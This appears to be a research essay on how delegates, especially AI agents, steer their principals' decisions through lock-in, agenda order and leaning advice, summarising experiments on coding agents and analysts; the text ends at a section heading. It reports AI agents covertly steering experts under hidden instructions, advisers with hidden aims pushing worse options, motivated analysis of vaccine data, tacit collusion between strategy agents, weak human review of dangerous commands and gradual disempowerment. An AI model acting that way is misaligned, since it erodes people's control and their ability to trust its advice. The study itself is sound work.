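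Neither colour has to take over this urn. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes a general version, in which the chance of adding a black ball can depend in any way on the current share of black balls. Suppose someone draws three balls each time, putting each back before drawing the next, and then adds one ball of the colour drawn more often. A lead then reinforces itself more strongly, and one colour eventually makes up nearly the whole urn.

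In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur, one of several people who independently discovered the general urn, models buyers who arrive in random order and choose between two technologies that both improve with use. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example. A buyer who prefers A initially gets a benefit of 10 from A and 8 from B, and each figure rises by 1 for every ten earlier purchases of that technology. For a buyer who prefers B, the starting figures are reversed. Once A is more than 20 purchases ahead, even buyers who prefer B do better with A. Everyone then buys A, so its lead keeps growing and B never recovers.

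The same arithmetic shows what a lean can do. Suppose the two foundries improve in this way, and the assistant picks the first with a fixed probability p until one foundry is more than 20 orders ahead. The chance that the firm locks in to the first foundry is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)²¹)

which gives these results:

| Assistant picks the first foundry | Chance of lock-in to the first foundry | Average number of orders before lock-in |
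|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 441 |
| 51% | 70% | 417 |
| 55% | 98.5% | 204 |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 105 |

An assistant that leans 55% toward the first foundry gives it 55% of the orders if there are no increasing returns. When there are, the same lean almost always leads to that foundry getting all later orders. A neutral assistant also locks the firm in to one supplier, but luck determines which one.

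Lock-in can start with ordinary habit. According to Puffert, the engineer George Stephenson built early railways to a track width he knew from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. Later engineers mostly preferred wider track, but builders of new lines had good reason to match neighbouring ones, and Stephenson's width is now used on more than half of the world's railway routes.

### Would a sensible firm let this happen?

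Puffert also reports the main objection to Arthur, which Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made in 1995. If people can see that one option will be better in the long run, and can coordinate, they have a strong incentive to avoid locking in to the worse one. Suppose A yields 10 at first and 0.1 more for each earlier choice of A, while B yields 4 at first and 0.3 more for each earlier choice of B. Anyone who looks only at the next choice will pick A every time, even though 100 choices of A yield a total of 1,495 and 100 choices of B yield 1,885. In a market, the owner of B could sell below cost to attract early buyers and make up the loss later.

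A firm that places all the orders itself would not need the seller's help, since it would receive the whole gain from B. This makes the objection stronger for a single firm than for a market of strangers. Delegation weakens the objection, because the person who could look ahead no longer places the orders. An assistant whose manager judges each order separately will pick A. B's total overtakes A's only after about 60 orders, so A would still be ahead at a review after 50, and his choice would look right. This would not count as drift, because any assistant under the same manager would have done the same, whatever his leanings.

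Puffert answers that in the historical cases people usually could not foresee which option would turn out better. Neither side has a decisive example. In the most famous case, the QWERTY keyboard supposedly survived even though the rival Dvorak layout was much faster. Liebowitz and Margolis cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2% to 6%, which is hardly worth the cost of retraining every typist.

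### The order of votes

The order of decisions can determine the outcome even when the options never change. Suppose three directors share a budget of 90, and each starts with 30. A proposal to split it 45, 45 and 0 passes with the votes of the first two. The next proposal gives the first director 88 and the others 1 each, and it passes with the votes of the first and third. A wasteful plan then gives the first director nothing and the others 2 each, and it passes with the votes of the second and third. Each director always voted for the option that gave them more money, but all three end up with less than they started with.

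McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved a general theorem about such paths. It covers policies that differ in several respects at once, such as how much to spend and on what. According to *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, an online summary, the theorem applies when there is no equilibrium, meaning that every policy loses a majority vote to some alternative. A chain of majority votes can then lead from any policy to any other. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences. Whoever sets the order of votes can reach almost any outcome, including one that everybody likes less than some alternative.

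This power depends on members voting on each proposal without thinking about the next, and on someone being able to stop the voting at the right moment. Given the chance, the directors would all vote to return to 30 each. *Limits on Agenda Control*, by Feld, Grofman and Miller, also finds that a committee is much easier to move towards the centre of its members' views than away from it, so plausible sequences of votes will probably end near the centre.

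McKelvey's theorem is about groups, and a single principal who ranks her options consistently can't have preferences that form a cycle. But principals often use rules of thumb that can produce cycles, as committee votes can. Suppose the head of purchasing compares foundries two at a time and keeps whichever is better on at least two of price, speed and quality. With three foundries, the first can beat the second, the second can beat the third, and the third can beat the first. An assistant who decides which two she compares first therefore chooses the winner.

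### An industry run by AI strategists

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an industry in which every firm lets its own AI agent choose its strategy. Each agent has a list of business models, possibly trillions of them, and a set of theories about what each would earn. In every period, the agent picks the business model it expects to be most profitable over a fixed number of future periods, and the firm carries it out. The agent then updates its forecasts, but it sees results only for what the firm did.

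Neshenko and Ryall prove that such an industry eventually settles into a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent comes to forecast its own firm's path almost perfectly, and it makes the best choices available if those forecasts are right. But its beliefs about options it has stopped trying, or never tried, can stay wrong forever.

In their worked example, two firms sell the same product. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Each firm can produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units. The firms' agents begin with rough estimates that these options will earn 837, 778 and 534, so both choose 22.5. Ignoring random noise in the prices they observe, each firm earns 1,013. Either could have earned 1,125 by switching to 30 while its rival stayed at 22.5, but neither ever finds out. Since 22.5 earns more than the agents expected, they have even less reason to try another option.

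The starting estimates act as a lean. If both agents had started with a slightly higher estimate for 30 than for 22.5, each firm would have produced 30 and earned about 900. That would have been more than the agents expected from 22.5, so they would have kept choosing 30. Customers would have paid 40 per unit instead of 55. In the first case, the firms share a monopoly's profits without any contact between their agents, which can also happen with pricing algorithms.

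A manager could break the pattern by adding a new business model to her agent's list, which would start a fresh round of learning. Neshenko and Ryall find that she may sensibly decide not to, because the search costs money, profits fall while the agents relearn, and rivals may respond by competing harder. The more profitable the existing business, the more a search puts at risk. With one set of numbers in their formula, a search with an expected gain of about 5 puts only 2 at risk if the present business is worth 20, but nearly 10 if it is worth 100. If the manager weighs this up and leaves the agent alone, she has knowingly accepted the course, so the working test would not count it as drift. She has not knowingly accepted it if she never noticed that her agent had stopped trying new things.

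Nobody has observed such an industry. The proof assumes that the market's underlying rules never change and that each agent's theories include the correct one for its own path. Neshenko and Ryall chose these generous assumptions to show that even a very capable AI strategist can get stuck. They also note that managers without AI fall into similar traps, so a firm that took strategy back from its AI agent would not necessarily escape them.

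### From one industry to a whole society

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies the argument to society as a whole. It starts by observing that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. As AI systems become able to do more of this, each organisation has reason to use them in place of people, and those that hold back are at a competitive disadvantage. People then have less influence through their wages, votes and individual choices, because institutions depend on them less.

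The losses also reinforce one another. Firms that no longer need many workers can still lobby governments, and a state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less need to please its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could eventually lose the means to reverse the process, without any AI system seizing power or planning to. CBS News later covered this scenario in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026), which quotes a researcher who calls it "a civilization-scale problem".

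Some reply that AI systems which truly serve their users would protect them. A citizen could ask her AI adviser who was gaining influence and what to do about it. This works if she can act on the advice on her own, but a firm that keeps its workers while its rivals automate may go out of business. Others reply that people could keep control through ownership, as shareholders do without working in the firm. But as Aghion and Tirole observed, shareholders often have limited control, and property rights last only as long as a state enforces them. Some people in the industry reject the forecast itself. The Harvard Crimson reported that in 2026 the OpenAI executive Dean Ball rejected a "silent consensus" that AI will sideline humans.

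*Gradual Disempowerment* offers a chain of plausible steps but does not estimate how likely the whole chain is. The pressure it describes comes from competition rather than from a delegate's lean. The leans of many unrelated delegates would largely cancel out across a society, but competition pushes every organisation in the same direction. An AI agent with a different lean would face the same pressure to replace people. In that respect, the process resembles the cases of the pump maker whose first foundry was a tenth cheaper on nearly every order and the railway in Ithaca. A society could lose control in this way without any particular delegate gaining it. If most organisations relied on copies of a few models, shared leans could add to the pressure.

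### The case for small steps

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959) that small steps are usually the safer way to make policy. Officials can't list every option, agree on every value or predict every consequence, so a grand plan requires knowledge they don't have. In practice they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, try one, and adjust. They can roughly predict the effects of the next step from past ones, and can usually correct a mistake before it does much harm. Lindblom also thought that most of the important interests had an agency or group that would object when a policy neglected them.

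On this view, delegating small decisions is a sound way to protect a principal from her own large mistakes. A head of purchasing who buys castings one at a time can change her mind each week, whereas if she signed a ten-year contract with one foundry, she would learn of her error too late.

Arthur's work shows when she could. An earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), compares increasing returns with the opposite case, in which an option becomes less attractive as more people choose it. For example, good sites for hydroelectric dams run out, so each new dam costs more. Suppose the foundries behave like this, so that each payoff in the earlier example falls by 1 for every ten orders instead of rising. Once the first foundry is more than 20 orders ahead, the second is the better choice for every order, so the lead shrinks. After 10,000 orders,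 an assistant who leans 55% towards the first foundry has given it a surplus of at most 21. The same lean would have produced a surplus of about 1,000 if past orders had no effect, and would almost certainly have eliminated the second foundry under increasing returns.

Lindblom's argument also depends on feedback about the options that nobody chose. The AI strategists in Neshenko and Ryall's model take small steps and correct every error they can see, yet they never discover the more profitable option. Lindblom similarly conceded that officials who move step by step may overlook an excellent policy because nothing in past policies suggests it. His watchdogs partly remedy this by bringing in information and preferences that the officials lack. They would be less useful if they all relied on the same AI model for their analysis.

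Deliberate exceptions can keep an alternative available. Mailler describes urns in which each draw adds balls of both colours. If every draw adds two balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the share of red always approaches a half in the long run, even if the urn starts with a million red balls and one black. Similarly, the pump maker could have a rule that sends some orders to the second foundry whatever the assistant prefers. The firm would pay slightly more on those orders but keep a second supplier to compare with the first.

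The later a correction comes, the larger it has to be. With the payoffs from Arthur's model, a buyer who naturally prefers B needs a discount of just over 0.1 to choose it when A is 21 purchases ahead. When A is 100 ahead, the discount has to exceed 8, which is most of what B was worth to that buyer at the start. Small steps are easy to reverse for some time after the outcome has become predictable, but only if someone is tracking the total.

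## Experiments with people who direct or approve a delegate

People who hand work to an AI agent usually assume they still make the important decisions. They expect the agent to write the code and give advice, while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes this assumption and summarises a trial that tested it, which *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports in full. The trial is the closest experimental test of drift so far, because it gave similar people delegates that leaned in different directions and left everyone free to overrule them.

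### Fifty analysts and a coin

Fifty professional analysts each spent about an hour using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on a statistical study for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend a voluntary advisory service to all its farms or close it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worth extending. The board did not say how to measure productivity, according to a Chinese-language account of the trial, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

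Each analyst had to make four choices on the way to a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the two defensible options for each one, and 新智元 gives the share of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
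| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count for more | 90% |
| Method | Compare how farms changed over time | Compare farms directly, adjusting for their differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | Only those that enrolled | The full membership | 81% |

For each analyst, virtual coin flips that the analyst did not know about decided which option the agent would favour on each of four choices and in the final recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat the assigned option as its own view, to bring it up when the analysis reached that point, and to make the strongest case the data allowed. The instructions also forbade the agent to lie, invent figures or hide unfavourable results, and let it change its view if the evidence clearly refuted that view.

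Across the four analytical choices, the analysts picked the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That means about 86% of analysts chose an option when their agent favoured it and about 14% chose it when their agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). If nobody picked an option to defy the agent, roughly seven in ten choices would have gone the other way if the agent had favoured the other option. The first half of the working test requires this comparison, which the pump maker could not make because it had only one order book.

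Many of the analysts probably had no settled view to give up. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent stated its side first on 77% of the choices. On 39% of them, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives.

In the 38 cases where an analyst had already stated a preference, the analyst switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. According to 新智元, one analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a detailed plan before handing it to the agent. The agent argued against the plan on two of the four choices, and the analyst accepted its recommendation in a single line.

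The 6% is a useful baseline because experts also change their minds without any prompting. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. On a ten-point scale, one person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before the change was clearly more than noise, so a single reversal is weak evidence of deference. But ordinary changes of mind should not depend on a hidden coin flip, so they can't account for a difference of 72 percentage points.

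### From four choices to a recommendation

The four choices were tactical, and the strategic decision was what to do with the advisory service. The choices could affect that decision because each could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. Suppose a middling analysis estimates a gain of 3.5%, and each choice moves the estimate by one point. An agent that makes all four choices in the direction that raises the estimate would report 7.5%, and one that makes them all in the other direction would report −0.5%. The board would get opposite advice about the same farms, even though neither report contained a false number.

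The agent's direct push on the recommendation had a smaller and less certain effect. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent was against it. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the agent's lean had no effect, a result at least this strong would still occur about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% cutoff. With about 25 people on each side, the gap amounts to four or five analysts. The researchers also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimates. That effect was 23 points and even less certain (p = 0.110).

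The agent's leans on the four earlier choices predicted the outcome much better. On their own, they correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The analysts seem to have mostly drawn their own conclusions from their estimates, but the agent's leans had already shaped those estimates. A principal who guards only the final decision protects the step where this agent had the least direct influence.

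The 82% comes from an exploratory analysis, which makes it weaker evidence than the 86%. Four coin flips have 16 combinations, so each combination covers only about three analysts. Even if the flips had no effect, a rule that picked the most common recommendation within each combination would match about three quarters of the analysts it was based on by chance. Simpler rules gain less from chance. The result makes sense given how close the estimates were to the threshold, but it needs to be repeated with new analysts.

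### Persuaded, or just going along

After the task, the analysts explained their choices in a questionnaire, without access to their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. In their explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Average confidence in their conclusions was 71 out of 100 among those who had followed the agent on all four choices and 73 among those who had departed from it at least once.

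The 15% is easy to overinterpret because the questionnaire asked why the analysts had chosen one option over another, and a person who finds an argument convincing will repeat it without saying where she heard it. The agent's arguments were also honest. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along.

Either way, the analysts did not know that they were letting the agent's preferences decide whether the service survived. An analyst who was persuaded to measure yield per hectare had knowingly chosen only that measure. A real board would know even less, because it would receive a report signed by an expert, with nothing in it to suggest that the same expert might have advised the opposite after working with a different agent.

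People are also poor judges of a delegate that is working against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and they increased the share of people who preferred one by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and up to 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, most people still called these advisers helpful (86.8% and 78.9% for the two kinds), compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser.

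In Anthropic's Project Deal experiment, AI agents traded goods for the company's employees. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse prices. They rated the fairness of their deals almost the same as people with the stronger model did (4.06 versus 4.05). Of the 28 people who had used both models, 11 preferred the run with the weaker one. A principal's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that her delegate is serving her well.

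### How far the analysts' trial can be generalised

The trial had one task and synthetic data, and the analysts were new to farming. Just under a third of them had at most two years' experience in analysis. No real farm depended on the answer, and in Aghion and Tirole's model people check more when they have more at stake, so analysts with a real client might have resisted more, though they might also have had less time. A single session also can't show whether, over months of work, people learn to discount an agent's lean or come to rely on it more.

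The instructions to argue for one side are a more serious limitation, since an ordinary agent may push its preferences less. But the agent does have preferences, since it made the same five choices in 91% of runs without an assigned lean, according to KIberblick. In ordinary use, these preferences would not cancel out across many analysts as the trial's leans largely would have, because coin flips spread those leans evenly over both options. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that many teams using the same model could reach a false consensus.

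That 91% is compatible with the finding by Alizadeh and colleagues that copies of Claude Code varied as much in their methods as human teams did. Their study compared 174 detailed choices, and two analyses can differ on most of those while agreeing on the five that determine the answer.

The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan, but only after the first 17 analysts had begun. Registering a plan in advance prevents researchers from choosing whichever calculation looks best after seeing the results. The late registration hardly matters for an effect as large as 72 points, but it matters more for the 17-point effect, because a small change in method could move that result across the usual threshold for statistical significance.

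Experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably weaken the agent's influence, although a sample of 50 would only reveal large differences. Expertise did matter in a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), in which 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, but they finished less of the test. The two findings are compatible because expertise helps people find mistakes, and an agent that favours one of two defensible options has not made a mistake.

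How people use the delegate may matter as much as how much they know. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 software developers, in which AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test except when developers used the AI system for explanations instead of delegating the work to it. A principal who delegates the work may gradually lose some of the understanding she needs to overrule the delegate, though the trial was too short to show that.

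Analysts who used the agent still made serious errors less often than those who worked alone. Three of the 50 with an agent (6%) made errors that invalidated their results, compared with six of another 11 (55%) who did the task without AI. The typical analyst took 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. The 11 chose to work unaided, so something else about them may explain part of the difference. But the gap in error rates is a strong reason to look for a remedy that keeps the agent.

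### Approving one command at a time

The analysts discussed their choices with the agent, but many people who supervise a coding agent only approve or refuse its requests to run a command. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of such requests. Most requests are harmless, so the figure doesn't show how well people would spot a harmful one.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one routine request. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no harm.

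Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% among testers who saw it early in a session to about 5% among those who had already dealt with 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates come from different people. If the command's timing was not random, some of the decline could be because the testers who get through 50 requests differ from the rest, perhaps by clicking faster.

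An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused only six that the check had allowed, so together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%). In this experiment, human review added almost nothing to the automated check.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had a stake in how the comparison came out. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. But even if a person working on her own project rejected three times as many dangerous commands as they did, she would still approve more than half of them.

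The experiment measured how well people catch errors, which is easier than noticing drift. A reviewer who misses six out of seven dangerous commands is very unlikely to notice that a long series of harmless ones favours a particular supplier or design. The automated check would not catch that pattern either, because Anthropic designed it to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

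### When people do not defer to machines

Psychologists call the tendency to follow an automated system despite contrary evidence "automation bias". It is less universal than the testers' results might suggest. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in the Netherlands and reported the results in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They gave people a prediction along with information that cast doubt on it. Some people believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. In experiments with 605 and 904 people, and then with 1,345 civil servants, they found no sign that people followed the algorithm more readily than the expert.

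The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them wary. This kind of null result also shows only that people treated the two sources alike, which they could do by deferring too much to both. Drift can begin with either source, so a principal would need to know how much people defer to any adviser.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military task, identifying aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so the results don't show how trained officers would behave, but they suggest that a short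 introduction to AI could increase over-reliance on it.

Following a machine can also be the right thing to do. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft AI agent that helps security analysts review emails reported as possible fraud. Analysts who used it identified up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Part of the efficiency gain came from how the agent ordered the queue. Microsoft was testing its own product, but control over order is fairly safe in a set-up like this, because the security team knowingly gave the agent that job and can check whether each email was an attempt at fraud.

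### A flying club votes on its aircraft

The order of questions is more dangerous when there is no correct answer to check against. Charles Plott and Michael Levine showed this in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), which grew out of a flying club's decision about which new fleet of aircraft to choose. Levine and Plott were members and helped draw up the meeting's agenda. They knew roughly what the other members wanted, and they arranged the questions so that the votes would lead to the fleet they preferred, which the club then chose.

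For example, in a made-up club of ten, four members want only small planes, four want only large planes, and two want a mixed fleet. The first eight all have a mixed fleet as their second choice, while the other two have small planes second. In a direct vote, a mixed fleet would beat either of the others by six to four.

Suppose members vote for whichever answer includes their favourite fleet. If they are first asked whether to have one type of plane or a mixture, "one type" wins by eight to two, and small planes then beat large ones by six to four. If they are first asked whether to have any large planes, "yes" wins by six to four, and a mixed fleet then beats an all-large one by six to four.

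McKelvey's theorem applies when every option loses to some other option. This club has an option that beats all the others, but it can still lose because of the agenda. Members can prevent that by thinking ahead. The four who want large planes could foresee that choosing "one type" would lead to a fleet of small ones, and vote for a mixture at the start.

One club could have reached its decision for other reasons, so Plott and Levine also ran laboratory experiments. They paid participants according to which option their committee chose, so the researchers knew what each option was worth to each person. In their model, members choose between sets of options by simple rules, such as voting for the set that contains their favourite, avoiding the one that contains their least favourite, or choosing the one with the higher average value. Committees with the same preferences reached different decisions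 under different agendas, and the model had predicted most of those decisions.

The club's members had let two people arrange a meeting and had not meant to let them choose the aircraft. Plott and Levine steered the vote on purpose, but an agenda can have the same effect when nobody has considered how it would affect the result. An AI agent that asks its user one question at a time also sets an agenda, and the user may find, as the club did, that her first answer ruled out the option she would have preferred.

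### People who keep authority at a cost

The analysts let a delegate settle most of their choices, but Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening found in *The Lure of Authority* (2013) that people care a good deal about authority. In their laboratory version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal could give her subordinate the right to choose a project. Both then decided how much to spend on investigating the projects, as in the model.

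Principals often kept the right to decide even when they would have earned more by giving it away. Those who held it also spent more on information than would have maximised their earnings, while many subordinates spent too little. Keeping authority therefore lowered principals' earnings, both because they spent extra on information and because the subordinates advising them were often less well informed.

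So there is little evidence that people casually give away their authority when the transfer is an explicit choice. When participants were asked who should decide, many paid to keep control. Nobody asked the analysts in Anthropic's trial whether they wanted the agent to choose their method, and that choice passed to the agent while they were discussing crop yields and farm sizes. If this explains the difference, a principal might guard her authority much better if someone told her which decisions were about to determine the direction of the work, but neither experiment tested that directly.

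### Giving the delegate less room to lean

A principal can also limit a delegate's influence by writing a more exact brief before work begins. The cooperative's board did not define productivity, and analysts followed their agents more often on how to measure it than on any other choice. The board could have made that choice itself by adding one sentence to the brief.

In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) tested how much a clearer brief helps. Yang first measured which claims four AI agents found more plausible, then asked them to analyse synthetic data about those claims. In the medical task, Yang presented the same 20,000 patient records as data on the effect of alcohol, an unnamed exposure or a Covid-19 vaccine on a rare cancer. The agents had rated alcohol the most likely cause and the vaccine the least likely.

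The records contained a real harmful effect, which an agent would find by adjusting for differences between patients that existed before the exposure. Also adjusting for later medical visits and medication would remove much of the effect from the estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 chose an analysis with those later measures in 6% of runs about alcohol and 66% of runs about the vaccine. After first running the correct analysis, it also ran an average of about 4.5 more commands when the subject was the vaccine, compared with 1.1 for alcohol.

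Yang then clarified the brief for one of the agents, GLM-5.2. With the original brief, the agent reported harm in 100% of runs about alcohol and 12% of runs about the vaccine, a gap of 88 points. The gap fell to 72 points when Yang told the agent that the aim was to measure the total effect of the exposure, and to 54 when Yang also pointed out that the visits and medication came after the exposure.

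The clearer brief removed more than a third of the gap. But Yang tried it on only one model and one task, and the final version nearly specified which analysis to run. A principal can write a brief like that only if she already knows which choice matters. The medical task also had a correct answer, unlike the choices in the analysts' trial. The agents also leaned in Yang's election and forecasting tasks, where several methods were defensible, but Yang did not test a clearer brief on those tasks.

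The choice of delegate may matter more than the wording of the brief. Another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached nearly the same yes-or-no conclusions in the medical and forecasting tasks whatever the subject was. It often applied a fixed rule whether or not the results suited its earlier beliefs. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) ran a small market in which AI agents exchanged books on behalf of employees, then reran it with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected how well agents negotiated more than the instructions did.

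Instructions can also fail to bias an agent. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers gave two coding agents an anti-immigration view before setting them the immigration question that Alizadeh and colleagues used. The agents' average estimates barely moved, while human researchers' estimates had shifted toward their own views on immigration. An opinion in a prompt may therefore have less influence than the beliefs an agent already has. This is more reassuring about biased users than about agents with biases their users don't know about.

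Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could make the best case for both options, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Turner recommends that analysts tell their agents to point out each judgement call, and that the analysts work out how their conclusions would change under the alternatives before signing anything. The trial did not test these remedies, but it gives some idea of how well asking first might work. Analysts who had stated a view before the agent disagreed kept it 40% of the time, which is far more independence than the analysts showed overall. However, people who volunteer an opinion may already have been harder to move.

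## Records of how AI agents are used, and whether they stay within their mandate

Records of ordinary use cover far more people than the experiments did, working on things that matter to them. But nobody randomly assigned the agents' leanings, so these records can't show how the work would have turned out with a different delegate. Most of the records also come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent they describe.

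### Who decides in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect users' privacy, an AI model read the transcripts. It listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified them as planning or execution. Planning decisions set the task, the general approach and what counted as finished. Execution decisions covered details such as the programming language, the code, the files to edit and the commands to run. On average, the model attributed about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions to the user, and the rest to Claude.

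Most principals would probably want a division like this, in which they make the plans and the delegate carries them out. But planning and execution don't correspond exactly to strategic and tactical decisions. The choice of programming language counts as execution here, although a firm may have to keep using that language for years. Claude also made about 30% of the planning decisions. At that rate, someone who holds 100 sessions with ten planning decisions in each leaves about 300 of them to Claude. Those 300 would have little combined effect if they were unrelated, but if 50 of them affect whether the firm builds its own software or rents it, Claude's preference could settle that question. The averages look the same in both cases because each session is scored separately.

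Transcripts also don't reliably show whose idea a decision was. When an analyst in Anthropic's trial dropped parts of a detailed plan at the agent's urging, the choice could have been credited to the analyst, who made it, or to the agent, whose advice determined it. Users can therefore be credited with a large share of planning decisions even when the agent influenced them considerably.

Anthropic checked the model's classifications where it could. Automatic logs confirmed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as writing or changing code, but the logs don't record who decided on a change. A stronger model agreed with the classifications in most sessions. Human readers can't easily resolve the disagreements, because many sessions are too long and complex to label reliably. The study also excludes non-interactive use, in which Claude works without a person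 in the conversation. Such use makes up a substantial share of all activity, and people probably decide the least in it.

The number of steps an agent takes on its own is weak evidence of who is in charge. Claude took about 16 actions per instruction in sessions where it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about 8 where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. But it also took about 12 per instruction for people who seemed expert in the subject, compared with 5 for novices. An agent can work for a long time because an expert gave it an exact instruction, or because someone without a plan left it to make one.

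### Single requests and whole plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of single permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts a difference of this kind, since more depends on a plan than on a single command. Rejecting a plan is also easy, because the user can ask for another. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the official got his way because voters who rejected his proposal were left with a bad fallback.

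The 39% override rate is the best sign in these records that people use their authority to direct the work. Like any override rate, though, it is imperfect evidence. Some users may reject a plan only because they want more detail, and a user who accepts the third version has still chosen among plans that Claude wrote.

The 97%, on the other hand, understates how freely the agent acts, because many commands never produce a request. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking: 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent, such as permission to run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. These users knowingly gave up the small decisions, so the permissions are not drift in themselves. But a rule that someone writes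 for one afternoon's work stays in force for later work they did not have in mind.

People also supervise differently as they gain experience. The Decoder reports from an earlier Anthropic study that new users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% among people with roughly 750 sessions behind them. Yet experienced users interrupt more often. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, puts interruptions at 5% of turns for people with around 10 sessions and about 9% for more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between two messages from the user.)

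Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* takes this as a sign that people learn when oversight is necessary. The Decoder is more skeptical and stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the numbers. If experienced users set longer tasks, they could interrupt more often per turn without interrupting more often per action. The comparison is also between different people, and Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may not have changed the setting.

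Interruptions are no better than approvals at catching drift, because a tendency to favour one defensible option doesn't look wrong. Digital Watch reports that on complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. This helps the user, but it also means the agent often decides which choices the user gets to make.

Research from outside Anthropic supports the general picture more than the exact figures. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a 2025 study which found that experienced developers control coding agents by prompting them, approving their plans and validating the results. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analyses a separate set of usage records and productivity data from GitHub, where developers store and share code. Those usage records also come from Claude Code, so the analysis is independent but covers the same product.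 The records measure how long agents run between human messages, not who makes the decisions.

### A program that reviews the small decisions

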